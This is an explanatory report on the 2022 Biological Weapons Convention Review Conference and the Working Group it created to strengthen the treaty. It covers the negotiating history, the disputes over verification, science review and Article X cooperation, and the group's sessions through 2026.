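# The 2022 decision to create the Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group on strengthening the Convention

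## What did the Biological Weapons Convention lack when states met in 2022?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It has been in force since March 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. In December 2022, at the end of a three-week conference in Geneva, the countries bound by the Convention (its states parties) created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening it. Many also wanted a standing body to review developments in science and technology, but the states parties could not agree on one and left the Working Group to recommend how to set it up.

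In 2022 the Biological Weapons Convention had no mechanism for verification or investigation, as Chatham House's *Ukraine* (2022) points out, and no standing scientific body. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors carried out 160 industry inspections in 2022 and whose Scientific Advisory Board met three times that year. The biological treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, had a staff of three. *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023) puts the treaty's annual budget at $1.8 million, and some states parties paid their share late or not at all. Membership was a smaller problem. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counted 184 states parties at the end of 2022, with four more states that had signed but not ratified and nine that had done neither.

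### The articles and the review process

Five of the Convention's fifteen articles mattered most in the 2022 negotiations:

- Article V: states parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the Convention. Any of them can request a formal meeting for the purpose.
- Article VI: a state party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, with evidence, and all states parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
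- Article VII: states parties are to help a state exposed to danger by a breach of the Convention.
- Article X: states parties are to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and to avoid hampering one another's development.
- Article XII: states parties are to hold a conference to review how the Convention is working, taking new science and technology into account.

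The closest thing to routine reporting is a set of annual declarations called confidence-building measures, which began in 1987. Governments report on their research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes and disease outbreaks, but in practice this is voluntary. UNODA recorded 98 returns in 2022, from about 53 per cent of states parties, the highest figure to date. Because there are no inspectors, there is no routine way to check a return against what happens in the laboratories it describes.

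States parties make larger decisions at the Review Conference, which meets about every five years. They adopt texts by consensus, so a single government can block one by objecting. The text they adopt, the Final Document, normally has three parts. Part I is a procedural report. Part II is a political declaration, in which states parties reaffirm the Convention's aims and review it article by article. Part III contains the decisions on meetings, staff and further work until the next Review Conference. In 2022 states parties adopted no political declaration. Richard Guthrie observed in *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), his daily reports from Geneva for CBW Events, that because everything goes into one document, delegations have to assemble a balanced package rather than settle each issue separately. A state that cares mainly about Article X can therefore hold up a decision on science,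 and vice versa.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

States parties had already tried to give the Convention a system for checking compliance. A Special Conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began in 1995. By 2001 the negotiators had produced a 343-page draft full of brackets marking disagreements. Their chairman, Tibor Tóth, turned it into a 218-page compromise, under which states would have declared certain facilities and accepted visits to them. A new international organisation would have run the system. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that on 23 and 24 July 2001 speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision.

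The next day the United States rejected it. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that Washington could not support the text "even with changes". His main argument in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that inspection works for chemical weapons because the key ingredients come from a limited number of easily recognised plants, whereas almost any biological laboratory or plant of some size could turn to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Mahley argued that the protocol would have covered a nearly random selection of these sites and that inspectors would have visited a random subset of that selection, mostly in the countries least likely to be cheating, so a government hiding a weapons programme would have had little to fear.

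Mahley also objected that the protocol could expose the United States' biological defence programme, the largest declared by any participant. Visits could also give away trade secrets, since a competitor can learn something about a plant's market from its overall capacity alone. And some delegations wanted states to dissolve their export control arrangements once the protocol was in force. Mahley said the Convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty," and Washington refused to consider the demand.

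The number of facilities is the hardest objection to answer, and any later verification scheme has to deal with it, but it did not settle whether a partial system would have been better than none. Mahley acknowledged that other governments had examined the same text and found that it served its purpose despite its flaws. There was disagreement in Washington too. Secretary of State Colin Powell suggested that the Clinton administration would probably also have rejected the protocol, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. The delegations spent the rest of the session on a procedural report but could not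 agree on it because they disputed whether it should blame Washington.

The talks never resumed, but the Ad Hoc Group's mandate formally remained in place, and the 2022 decision contains a clause to protect it. Many developing countries still regard the protocol as unfinished. The Non-Aligned Movement (2022), to which most of them belong, told a preparatory meeting in April 2022 that it wanted to negotiate a binding protocol covering every article and including verification. It urged "the party rejecting negotiations", which it did not name, to reconsider. Its first priority, though, was Article X. The group argued that unjustified restrictions on the technology developing countries need to control disease, including for making some vaccines, should count as a violation of that article. It also warned that proposals for assessing compliance should not distract from strengthening the Convention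 as a whole.

This left the two sides wary of each other's smaller steps. A Western delegation might see voluntary transparency or a limited compliance exercise as progress, while a non-aligned one could see it as a substitute for the treaty it had been promised. The American position began to shift in late 2021, when Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins called for a process to examine compliance, which could lead to discussions on verification.

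### Talks without conclusions, and no standing review of science

In 2017, states parties agreed to hold annual expert meetings between Review Conferences. These meetings would discuss particular topics and feed into a yearly Meeting of States Parties. The experts exchanged experience, but four years of work produced no agreed result. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), states parties called the meetings an important forum but recorded their regret that they had reached no consensus on the experts' deliberations or on any possible outcome from them.

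That mattered particularly for science. One of the yearly expert meetings covered scientific and technological developments, but governments didn't agree on any conclusions from it either. The Review Conference also had to consider new science, but only once every five years and along with the rest of its agenda. For the 2022 conference, the preparatory committee asked the secretariat for a background paper on new science, but the secretariat was only to compile what states parties chose to submit. Nobody had the job of assessing the material and advising governments on what it meant for the Convention.

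Many states wanted a continuous, systematic review instead. Mackby and Katakam give gene editing as an example of the difficulty, because the same tools can improve medicine and agriculture or serve purposes the Convention prohibits. Seventeen organisations and 87 individual experts told the conference in the *Joint NGO Statement* (2022) that the technical barriers to developing biological weapons were continuing to erode. According to Guthrie's account for CBW Events, an ongoing review would identify both risks and opportunities and help governments keep their own laws up to date. The non-aligned group also pointed to the growing sophistication of synthetic biology, but saw it as further evidence of the need for a legally binding instrument.

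### A late start and an accusation

The preparations for the 2022 conference went badly. It should have met by 2021, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the last round of annual meetings, and states parties moved the conference first to August 2022 and then to 28 November. The presidency rotates among the regional groups, and it was the Non-Aligned Movement group's turn, but the preparatory committee opened in December 2021 without a clear nominee. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the group announced in January 2022 that it would hand the presidency to another group but kept its claim to the next one. In April the Western Group put forward Leonardo Bencini, Italy's incoming disarmament ambassador in Geneva, on condition that the conference move to the later date to give him time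 to consult. Bencini had less than eight months to prepare, which he told delegates at the opening was much shorter than usual.

Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and accused Ukraine and the United States of breaching the Convention. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes the accusation as the escalation of a low-level disinformation campaign that had been running for a decade. In *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (Russian Federation, 2022), Russia alleged that the Pentagon had financed work at 30 Ukrainian laboratories and that the United States had left such programmes abroad out of its confidence-building returns. It said that an anti-plague institute in Odessa held 422 units of cholera and 32 of anthrax, which it considered too many for peaceful purposes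 in a country without mass outbreaks of either. Russia also pointed to research on diseases carried by birds and bats, and to an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. It reasoned that someone must already have developed the drone, because a patent must contain a complete description. This does not follow, because an inventor can patent a device without having built it.

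The United States replied that it had no biological weapons programme and supported no weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Its ambassador told the Security Council that the sites were public health laboratories, which routinely study migrating animals to track the diseases they carry. The United States added that Russia had taken part in the same kind of cooperation for nearly two decades. Ukraine said that it had never developed, produced or stored biological weapons. Its delegate Yatsiuk (2022) later asked the Review Conference to press for international inspections of Russia's former Soviet facilities. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to claims by the Russian Defence Ministry*, the toxicologist Alastair Hay of the University of Leeds said he had seen no evidence for the claims. Guthrie reported that experts familiar with peaceful research programmes found nothing in the published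 material inconsistent with such research.

Russia took the matter through both of the Convention's procedures. At its request, states parties held a formal meeting under Article V in August and September 2022. The only earlier such meeting, in 1997, had considered a Cuban charge that the United States had spread crop-damaging insects. Delegations from 89 states parties and one signatory heard the three governments in private but reached no consensus on the outcome. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos reviewed the available statements and found that only Russia had asserted a breach. Eight states, including China, backed Russia's use of the procedure and thought questions remained to be answered, while 42 rejected the allegations. Another twelve took no side but supported the consultation process.

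In October Russia became the first country to invoke Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. Its submission contained the same information that states parties had seen in September. According to the United Nations summary of the session, Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Ebo added that the Convention gave no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council might start.

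The resolution needed nine votes, but on 2 November it received only two, from Russia and China. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), the verbatim record, contains their reasons. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the credible evidence Article VI requires, that no commission could finish the work in 28 days, and that a party to the war could not act as judge. Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for complaints made in good faith.

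Few governments believed Russia's allegations, but the affair drew attention to the Convention's lack of a verification mechanism. Russia, China and six other states argued in the *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2022) that the Article V meeting had confirmed the need for a protocol with effective verification. Mexico and India, which had declined to support Russia's resolution, also called for a verification mechanism. After the vote, the Russian delegate told the Security Council that his government would keep pursuing the alleged violations under the Convention. The Review Conference, where any state party could block a text, opened 26 days later.

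## How did the conference agree on a Working Group but not on a science and technology mechanism?

Governments with different aims came to the Review Conference wanting some kind of group to discuss how to strengthen the Convention. Every full draft of the decisions included both this group and a separate science body, so the group was not a late substitute for that body. Negotiators removed the design of the science body only on the last day. Most delegations had wanted more, but a few would not agree.

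### The proposals

The initial proposal came from the United States, whose rejection had ended the protocol talks in 2001. In late 2021, Bonnie Jenkins proposed a group to consider further measures, including some to "enhance assurance of compliance", according to Guthrie's reports for CBW Events. Canada and the Netherlands turned the idea into draft text for a temporary working group of experts. More than two dozen governments co-sponsored the text, according to the list of papers in the United Nations Final Document. In the opening debate, several Western states called for formal compliance measures more openly than they had when they expected Washington to object. The United States itself spoke favourably of "verification measures" in its statement, which Guthrie noted it had not done for many Review Conferences.

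Other governments wanted a group for other purposes. UNODA's list of working papers includes a Cuban proposal for an ad hoc group to strengthen the Convention through a legally binding protocol, and one from Kazakhstan for a working group to create an International Agency for Biological Safety. Russia held a briefing on its own plan for an open-ended working group. In the second week Pakistan proposed an ad hoc working group that would meet twice a year, on one topic each time. Few people expected the conference to restart negotiations on a protocol, but Bencini thought it might well agree on "the way forward to restart discussions on the issue of verification and compliance" (Global Issues, *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear*, 2022).

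The Non-Aligned Movement group's main institutional demand was a Cooperation Committee to help put Article X into practice. Earlier versions would have let the committee scrutinise refusals to export equipment and materials, a power that Western countries had strongly resisted. The version Azerbaijan introduced on the group's behalf on 9 December left this out. Several states, mostly non-aligned, spoke in favour, and no Western state commented. Mackby and Katakam report that the United States now accepted the idea of a cooperation body, and one American delegate told them, "We were rolling out the red carpet at this conference." The United States had previously opposed any such body because it feared that some members would use it to attack export controls.

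The science body had the widest support of all. Almost every statement that mentioned the subject favoured some form of continuous, systematic review, but governments differed over how to organise it. Switzerland proposed an advisory process, Canada and Germany submitted a paper on possible mechanisms, and Russia proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee. Bencini had asked several diplomats to seek agreement on particular subjects. His facilitator for science was Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had chaired the 2018 Meeting of States Parties. Gjorgjinski spent months working with delegations on terms of reference and rules of procedure, and North Macedonia submitted a draft as the last of the conference's 65 working papers.

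The result combined a group open to every state party with a small committee to prepare reports. The committee can write technical assessments, which a body open to 184 states is too large to do, and the open group includes the majority of governments, which would have no seat on the committee.

### Four versions of the text

The conference divided its work between the political declaration and the decisions on future work. The Committee of the Whole, in which all states parties take part, prepared the declaration by going through the Convention article by article in public. Bencini wanted the Drafting Committee to handle the decisions on future work. On 2 December Iran questioned whether that committee could deal with matters of substance, and Russia pointed out that the conference had not referred any text to it. As a compromise, the Drafting Committee's chair, Sara Lindegren of Sweden,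 presided over a closed informal meeting.

The first discussions of the package therefore took place in private. Guthrie still learned that at least one delegation strongly criticised the science review when the facilitators presented an early outline on 6 December. The review was the part of the package that a majority of delegations backed most vocally.

A fuller paper went out late on Sunday 11 December, at the start of the final week. The table compares it with the next two drafts, as Guthrie and Mackby and Katakam describe them, and with the Final Document.

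| Version | Group on strengthening the Convention | Science body | Article X body | New secretariat posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitators' paper, 11 December | Group of Experts, 15 days a year; topics include compliance, Article X and a possible international agency | Scientific Advisory Process, a hybrid | Article X Implementation Steering Group | Four |
| First official draft (CRP.2), 14 December | Group of Experts, 20 days a year; six topics, including science | Scientific Advisory Board, still a hybrid but with less detail | Article X Steering Group | Two |
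| Revised draft (CRP.2/Rev.1), 15 December | Working Group, 15 days a year; seven topics | Scientific Advisory Group, open to all, with a small Scientific Reporting Committee | Cooperation Advisory Group | Two |
| Final Document, 16 December | Working Group, 15 days a year; seven topics | None yet; the Working Group is to recommend a mechanism | None yet; the Working Group is to recommend a mechanism | One |

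The group changed little between drafts. On 14 December some delegations doubted that it should be a group of "experts" when several of its topics were political, and the next draft called it a Working Group. Others warned against overloading it, but the same draft added a seventh topic, on organisation, institutions and finance. The Philippines suggested that the group start with the structure of the Article X and science bodies. The conference eventually gave the group much the same task, although neither body existed by then.

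The proposal for the science body had been losing detail since Sunday. The 14 December draft removed so much that delegations had to ask how its parts would work together. According to Mackby and Katakam, even the 15 December draft would have left the Working Group to make recommendations on the body's mandate, membership and costs. But it would have established the body, and they believe substantive work could then have begun immediately.

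### Iran's rejection and the dispute over balance

Most speakers on Wednesday 14 December broadly supported the package, but towards the end of the day Iran rejected most of its substance. This worried other delegations because Iran had struck out the substantive parts of the previous Review Conference's outcome in 2016. It argued then that a serious programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable with the status quo and so reduce the pressure for a legally binding instrument. When someone asked the Iranian delegation after Wednesday's debate for its reason this time, it immediately answered "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions.

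We have that answer secondhand, from Guthrie, but it fits what Iran had said in public two weeks earlier. Eshragh Jahromi (2022), a senior official at the Iranian foreign ministry, argued in *Statement by HE. Mr Asadollah Eshragh Jahromi* that sanctions obstructed peaceful cooperation in biology and breached Article X. He wanted states parties to commit never to restrict trade for peaceful purposes in items such as medicines, vaccines, diagnostics and biological materials, and he called on the United States to lift its sanctions immediately. He supported the Cooperation Committee and new negotiations on a protocol, but set the condition that any review of science "should have tangible results for the developing States". Mackby and Katakam, however, say that Iran had long opposed a scientific advisory body.

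Iran was very concerned with Article X, yet it rejected a package containing an Article X steering group, a trust fund and an action plan, none of which would have lifted any sanctions. Iran's older argument may also have played a part. Earlier in the conference, some states had tried to give the Implementation Support Unit an open-ended mandate, but others blocked this, arguing that a binding agreement should one day replace the unit. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later advised caution about replacing the unit with an organisation with a comprehensive mandate before states had concluded a protocol.

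Guthrie objected to the Iranian position because verification was on the agenda for the first time in decades, so by rejecting the package Iran could also lose the path to the binding instrument it wanted. He thought developing countries would lose most, because the draft offered them far more on cooperation than earlier conferences had. This argument is persuasive if the new bodies would have produced real assistance, though the promise of assistance meant less to a government under sanctions.

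The argument over balance went beyond Iran. Some delegations complained on 14 December that the package treated science review and Article X unequally, while others replied that the two bodies dealt with different matters and complemented each other. Critics also objected that the 14 December draft put Article X first, arguing that the Convention was primarily a disarmament treaty. The next draft moved closer to the traditional order. Bencini took a similar view in Arms Control Today's *Assessing the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2023), an interview he gave days after the conference. He agreed that richer countries should transfer more technology but wanted Article X to be a "matchmaking arena", not a forum for development policy.

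### The last night

Bencini circulated the revised draft at 5.30 pm on Thursday 15 December, and delegations went into informal consultations. Guthrie could still follow the outline of these during the evening. The programme of meetings, including the Working Group, changed relatively little. Delegations discussed the cooperation and science bodies together. They edited the cooperation section but kept most of it, and they shortened the science section. At 11.10 pm a much smaller group moved to a room behind the conference hall, and Bencini's closed-door talks continued into the early morning. In the new draft that appeared on Friday afternoon, both bodies had become mechanisms for the Working Group to develop.

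Nobody has published an account of who objected to what in that room. Bencini said only that "there were countries that couldn't join the consensus" on the two bodies, and declined to name them. Iran is the obvious candidate, given its statement on Wednesday, but Bencini referred to more than one country. Russia had made its own proposal for a scientific committee, so it presumably didn't oppose the idea itself, though it may have disliked this design.

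It is also unclear why the cooperation body failed when its text had stayed in the draft for most of the evening. The most likely explanation is that delegations had linked it to the science body. Western delegations would have found it hard to accept a new Article X body without a science body, and many non-aligned ones would have resisted a science body without an Article X body. But a single government objecting to both would have had the same effect. Cost is a weaker explanation. Daniel Feakes, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, had told delegates that two-thirds of states parties paid less than $1,000 a year. Under the final package, a state paying $7,000 would pay about $8,000 the following year.

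The Working Group was easier to accept because it committed nobody to a result. It could discuss verification for states that wanted a protocol and Article X for states that wanted cooperation, and any state party could still block its recommendations. A standing science body would have produced advice whether or not every government liked it. It was also harder to negotiate because it was new. When Bencini edited the political declaration, he kept changes that nobody opposed and otherwise restored previously agreed wording. Negotiators had no previously agreed design for a science body, so they had to remove the proposed design or make it vaguer unless the objectors gave way.

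### How the political declaration fell

The political declaration failed over the allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. On 12 December Russia refused to let the Committee of the Whole attach the draft to its report. Iran, which had blocked the same step in 2016, this time suggested wording that might have saved the draft. The draft therefore reached the plenary without formal standing, and Bencini had to present it as his own proposal. Three days later it had 108 paragraphs and many unresolved disputes.

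Bencini opened the session on the last morning close to noon and asked whether everyone could accept the text. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes many minutes of near silence, a "consensus blinking game" in which each delegation waited for another to object first. Then Russia said it could not agree. The session lasted 14 minutes, and in the afternoon Bencini announced that he had removed the declaration.

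Accounts differ on who was responsible for the lack of consensus. Mackby and Katakam report that Russia wanted the text to call for further investigation of its allegations and to criticise the American and Ukrainian answers as insufficient, while many other delegations wanted only a factual statement that the consultative meeting had taken place. The Russian representative, Konstantin Vorontsov, blamed one unnamed country, presumably the United States, for blocking consensus. Bencini said Russia had proposed language the United States could not accept. Both accounts can be true, because Russia openly refused after failing to get wording that the United States would not accept. The Final Document records only that the conference could not reach consensus.

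In another report for CBW Events, Guthrie judged that losing the Solemn Declaration was perhaps worse than losing the review of individual articles, which delegations had at least discussed. The Declaration is the general statement of support for the Convention that opens this part.

Several practical proposals also disappeared on the way to the final text:

- The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a Chinese initiative on codes of conduct for scientists. The United States supported them and more than 140 scientific academies had adopted them.
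- A database of help available to a country under biological attack, which France and India had proposed under Article VII.
- SecBio, a biosafety and biosecurity platform that France, Senegal and Togo had proposed.
- Every reference to COVID-19 outside the procedural report, along with proposals to get more states to submit their confidence-building returns.
- Language on the equal participation of women. Guthrie wrote that no reference to gender survived, but the United Nations text does retain a phrase on the balanced involvement of men and women in recruiting secretariat staff.

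### The reception

The conference went through the remaining text paragraph by paragraph, deleted one paragraph, amended two and adopted the Final Document to loud applause at 6.14 pm on 16 December. Mackby and Katakam, who recorded the statements that followed, thought Lazhar Soualem of Algeria spoke for many in the room when he called the document a compromise that fell short of expectations but was still "an important step forward". Cuba's representative supported the new group but said the Convention's main weakness was still the lack of a verification mechanism. China's Li Song called the outcome a major breakthrough and a victory for multilateralism, but regretted the loss of the Tianjin Guidelines. Mexico's delegate was more critical and expressed disappointment that the decisions left out COVID-19 and "more mature, daring proposals" on preparedness and biosecurity.

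The goodwill ended that evening. Vorontsov welcomed the document, then accused the unnamed country of having blocked a protocol so that it could continue military activities around the world. Kenneth Ward of the United States answered that the Russian people faced no threat from the West, only from a government "driven by lies, hatred, and warmongering", and the American delegation then walked out.

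Outside the conference, opinions of the result depended largely on what people compared it with. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had failed to adopt a final document in August, and Lentzos records that a spokesperson for the UN Secretary-General called the Geneva outcome "a glimmer of hope". *Positive outcome of the Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, went further and announced the end of a stalemate of more than twenty years. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, described the result as a modest success but noted that both mechanisms had survived "only in a far weaker form".

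Guthrie compared the result with the drafts and called it "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", because the conference had removed what it could not agree on and left key decisions to the Working Group. He considered it a significant step that the group could discuss compliance, but asked whether the group would run into the same disagreements as the conference.

Bencini told Arms Control Today that the group was "as far as we could go" and that the conference would have achieved much more a year earlier, when the international climate was better. He expected Gjorgjinski's detailed plan to form the basis of later negotiations, but said "we don't know" why governments that had failed to agree in 2022 should agree next time.

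## What does the decision tell the Working Group to do?

The states parties set out the Working Group's task in paragraphs 8 to 11 of the Final Document's second part. Under paragraph 8, the group is open to every state party. Its aim is to "identify, examine and develop" measures that would strengthen the Convention and give it firmer institutions, and then recommend them. These measures can include "possible legally-binding measures". The states parties dealt separately, in paragraphs 18 and 19, with the cooperation and science mechanisms, the two bodies they had failed to create.

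The group can recommend measures but cannot bind anyone. Under the United Nations text, the group's recommendations go to states parties "for consideration and any further action", so a Review Conference or a Special Conference still has to decide. Guthrie warned in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that delegations would probably reopen the text at that stage. A binding verification system would take longer, because governments would have to negotiate a legal instrument and then ratify it. At the group's December 2025 session, some delegates thought a new organisation created in this way was at least a decade away.

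Negotiators chose the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in 2022 to avoid prejudging the result, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some delegations objected in 2022, and again in February 2026, that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others replied that a binding core could have voluntary measures around it. Delegations have also disagreed over how to word non-binding steps. In December 2025 Russia wanted to add "voluntary" to steps that the group would "encourage", while western European delegations thought the addition was unnecessary and would weaken the encouragement.

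Paragraph 8 also sets the condition that the measures should support international cooperation, research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". Guthrie traces this wording to the old dispute over Article X. Read literally, it would rule out most security measures, since an inspection takes up a laboratory's time and an export licence delays a shipment. The word "should" makes this guidance rather than a prohibition, but a government can still readily cite it against a proposal it dislikes.

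### The seven topics

Paragraph 8 lists seven topics without ranking them. UNIDIR noted in March 2023 that governments had also not settled the order of discussion or how outside experts would contribute. Many of the concrete proposals appear in the Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2025), which the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated that October. Delegations have revised it several times since.

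Topic (a) is cooperation and assistance under Article X, including help for countries building up their laboratories and expertise. Meyer's draft proposes an international laboratory network to arrange partnerships, training and expert advice. The main disagreement is over sanctions and export controls. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries want to keep the right to decide whether a shipment might contribute to a weapon. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations agreed in August 2026 on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, but only after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said.

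Topic (b), scientific and technological developments, is mainly about how governments and scientists handle new research. The draft encourages codes of conduct and "horizon-scanning", an organised effort to spot technologies open to misuse before they spread. The sharpest dispute is over the Tianjin Guidelines, which the 2022 conference dropped despite American support. In December 2025 the United States refused to endorse them in a paragraph that mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of them, but China had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and refused to weaken the wording further.

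There is also a dispute about which treaty should cover developments that involve both biology and chemistry. Iran argued that new developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention alone. Guthrie convincingly objects that if members of that convention reasoned the same way about biology, neither treaty would cover research that combines the two fields.

Under topic (c), confidence-building and transparency, the group discusses the annual declarations. Governments had submitted 117 by 9 December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row, but the Convention had 189 states parties. The draft proposes a network of experts to help governments fill in the forms. Bhutan told the group that the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than a lack of political will. Adding questions to the forms would make the declarations more informative but might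 reduce the number submitted.

Governments also disagree about what to add. Russia wants states to declare their military biomedical work in other countries, which was the subject of its accusations over Ukraine. Other delegations prefer voluntary measures such as peer review, in which states show one another how they comply. Some governments think these measures distract from verification. In August 2026 delegations provisionally agreed on wording to balance the two sets of proposals.

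Topic (d) is compliance and verification. Government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in the VEREX study in 1993, and CBW Events notes that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side since. The main proposal now is for further talks in another working group, also open to all states parties, which would meet for 20 days a year. It would study mandatory declarations, on-site measures and ways to investigate alleged breaches. The Implementation Support Unit estimated the cost at about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget. Under the October draft, the new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in about 2032.

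Delegations disagree about what to verify. In February 2026 the United States proposed concentrating on Article I, the basic ban, and Article II, the duty to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on helping anyone else acquire biological weapons. Others wanted to cover "all provisions", including Article X.

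Covering Article X would make the task much harder. An inspector can compare a laboratory's stocks with its declaration, but whether a country has shared enough technology is largely a political judgement. Even without Article X, governments must make a political judgement about how much verification is enough. Guthrie observes that doubling spending on assistance might fund twice as many projects, but doubling spending on verification does not double confidence in compliance.

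Topic (e), national implementation, concerns Article IV, which requires each state to prohibit and prevent biological weapons activity on its territory, including by private companies and individuals. The draft asks governments to appoint a national contact point to coordinate this work. Some delegations want governments to promote peaceful uses of biology as part of national implementation, while others would leave that to the Article X discussions. Some delegations also consider existing export controls too restrictive. Since every government makes its own laws, the group can do little beyond encouraging and assisting them. Guthrie found that the wording under discussion in December 2025 was no stronger than what states parties had agreed at earlier meetings.

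Topic (f) is assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII. The draft revives the database that the 2022 conference left out, with a register of mobile laboratories, response teams and individual experts. It also includes a template for asking the Security Council for help. Russia wants a clear line between preparing for an attack under Article VII and cooperation under Article X, and in December 2025 it questioned whether Article X assistance should go towards Article VII preparedness at all. Most delegations see no harm in an overlap, because a laboratory that can diagnose a natural outbreak is also useful after a deliberate one.

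Topic (g) covers organisational, institutional and financial arrangements. Meyer's October draft would raise the Implementation Support Unit's staff from four to seven and introduce a five-year budget. According to Guthrie, the first set of measures under discussion across all topics would cost two to three times the current budget. Kazakhstan is still pressing for wording on an international agency.

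The hardest institutional question is who may take decisions between Review Conferences. Some governments insist that only a Review Conference can, while others want to give some of its powers to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Guthrie reported that the debate included a rhetorical question about why states' judgement should be trusted only once every five years, when the same states attend both meetings, often in the same room. One possible reason for the resistance is that a government content with the present arrangements has little to gain from more frequent decisions.

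### Two mechanisms without a design

In paragraph 8 the conference decided "to establish" the Working Group. It decided "to develop with a view to establishing" each mechanism. The conference gave the group rules of procedure, meeting time and a date for its first session, but it did not give the mechanisms terms of reference, a budget or a start date, or decide who would sit on them.

Under paragraph 18, the cooperation mechanism is to "facilitate and support" the full implementation of Article X. Under paragraph 19, the science mechanism is to review and assess relevant developments and advise states parties. Paragraph 18 also specifies a mechanism "open to all States Parties", but paragraph 19 omits those words, so the science mechanism could be a smaller committee of experts.

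At the August 2025 session, delegations stressed that the Review Conference had already decided to develop the mechanisms, but had given the group a mandate only to discuss the seven topics. The text partly supports them. In paragraphs 18 and 19, the conference said that the group "will make appropriate recommendations" so that states parties can establish each mechanism. But the phrase "with a view to" expresses an intention, and a later conference must still create each body, so neither will be set up automatically if the group makes no recommendations.

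Science therefore appears in the decision twice, as topic (b) and as a mechanism, and so does cooperation. The science topic covers what governments should do about new science, while the mechanism concerns who should advise them. Meyer's draft covers the seven topics in one annex and each mechanism in its own. Separating the mechanisms from the topics also raised the question of whether states could adopt the mechanisms first, which later became a dispute about calling a Special Conference.

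Working out the missing details, such as who chooses the scientists, has taken years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a senior official selects the advisory board from governments' nominations, but the biological treaty has no such official. In August 2025 Meyer suggested that the President of the Review Conference make the selection. By February 2026 delegations had agreed on a committee of up to 25 members and were considering a plan for the mechanism's own chair to draw up the list before the conference met. Guthrie pointed out in CBW Events that the mechanism cannot have a chair before the conference if only a Review Conference can create it. Some delegations also wanted the experts to report by consensus, though many of them would accept a report that recorded differing views.

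Much of the argument over the cooperation mechanism is about money. In December 2025 Canada and Sweden said they had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa replied that its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult, but that it could pay an assessed contribution, a fixed share of a common budget. Delegations also disagreed over whether countries receiving help should pay part of a project's cost. Supporters thought this would give recipients a stake in the project, while opponents feared that even a small charge would keep some countries out.

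Paragraphs 18 and 19 do not make either mechanism depend on the other. Politically, however, delegations treat them as a pair, and CBW Events judged that neither was likely to be adopted alone. In August 2026 delegations reordered paragraphs so that the two draft decisions would match.

### Why the Ad Hoc Group is still there

In paragraph 9 the conference noted that creating the Working Group was "without prejudice" to the 1994 mandate of the Ad Hoc Group and did not "supersede, supplant or change it". The Ad Hoc Group's task was to negotiate a binding protocol, while the Working Group only has to consider whether binding measures are possible. A government that still wanted the protocol might have feared that accepting the new mandate meant giving up the stronger one.

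The Final Document does not record who asked for the clause. The clause addresses the concerns of the Non-Aligned Movement group and also suits Russia and China, which had called for a protocol earlier in 2022. China repeated that call in a policy paper in November 2025. The clause was a small concession for the United States because it does not require anyone to reconvene the Ad Hoc Group.

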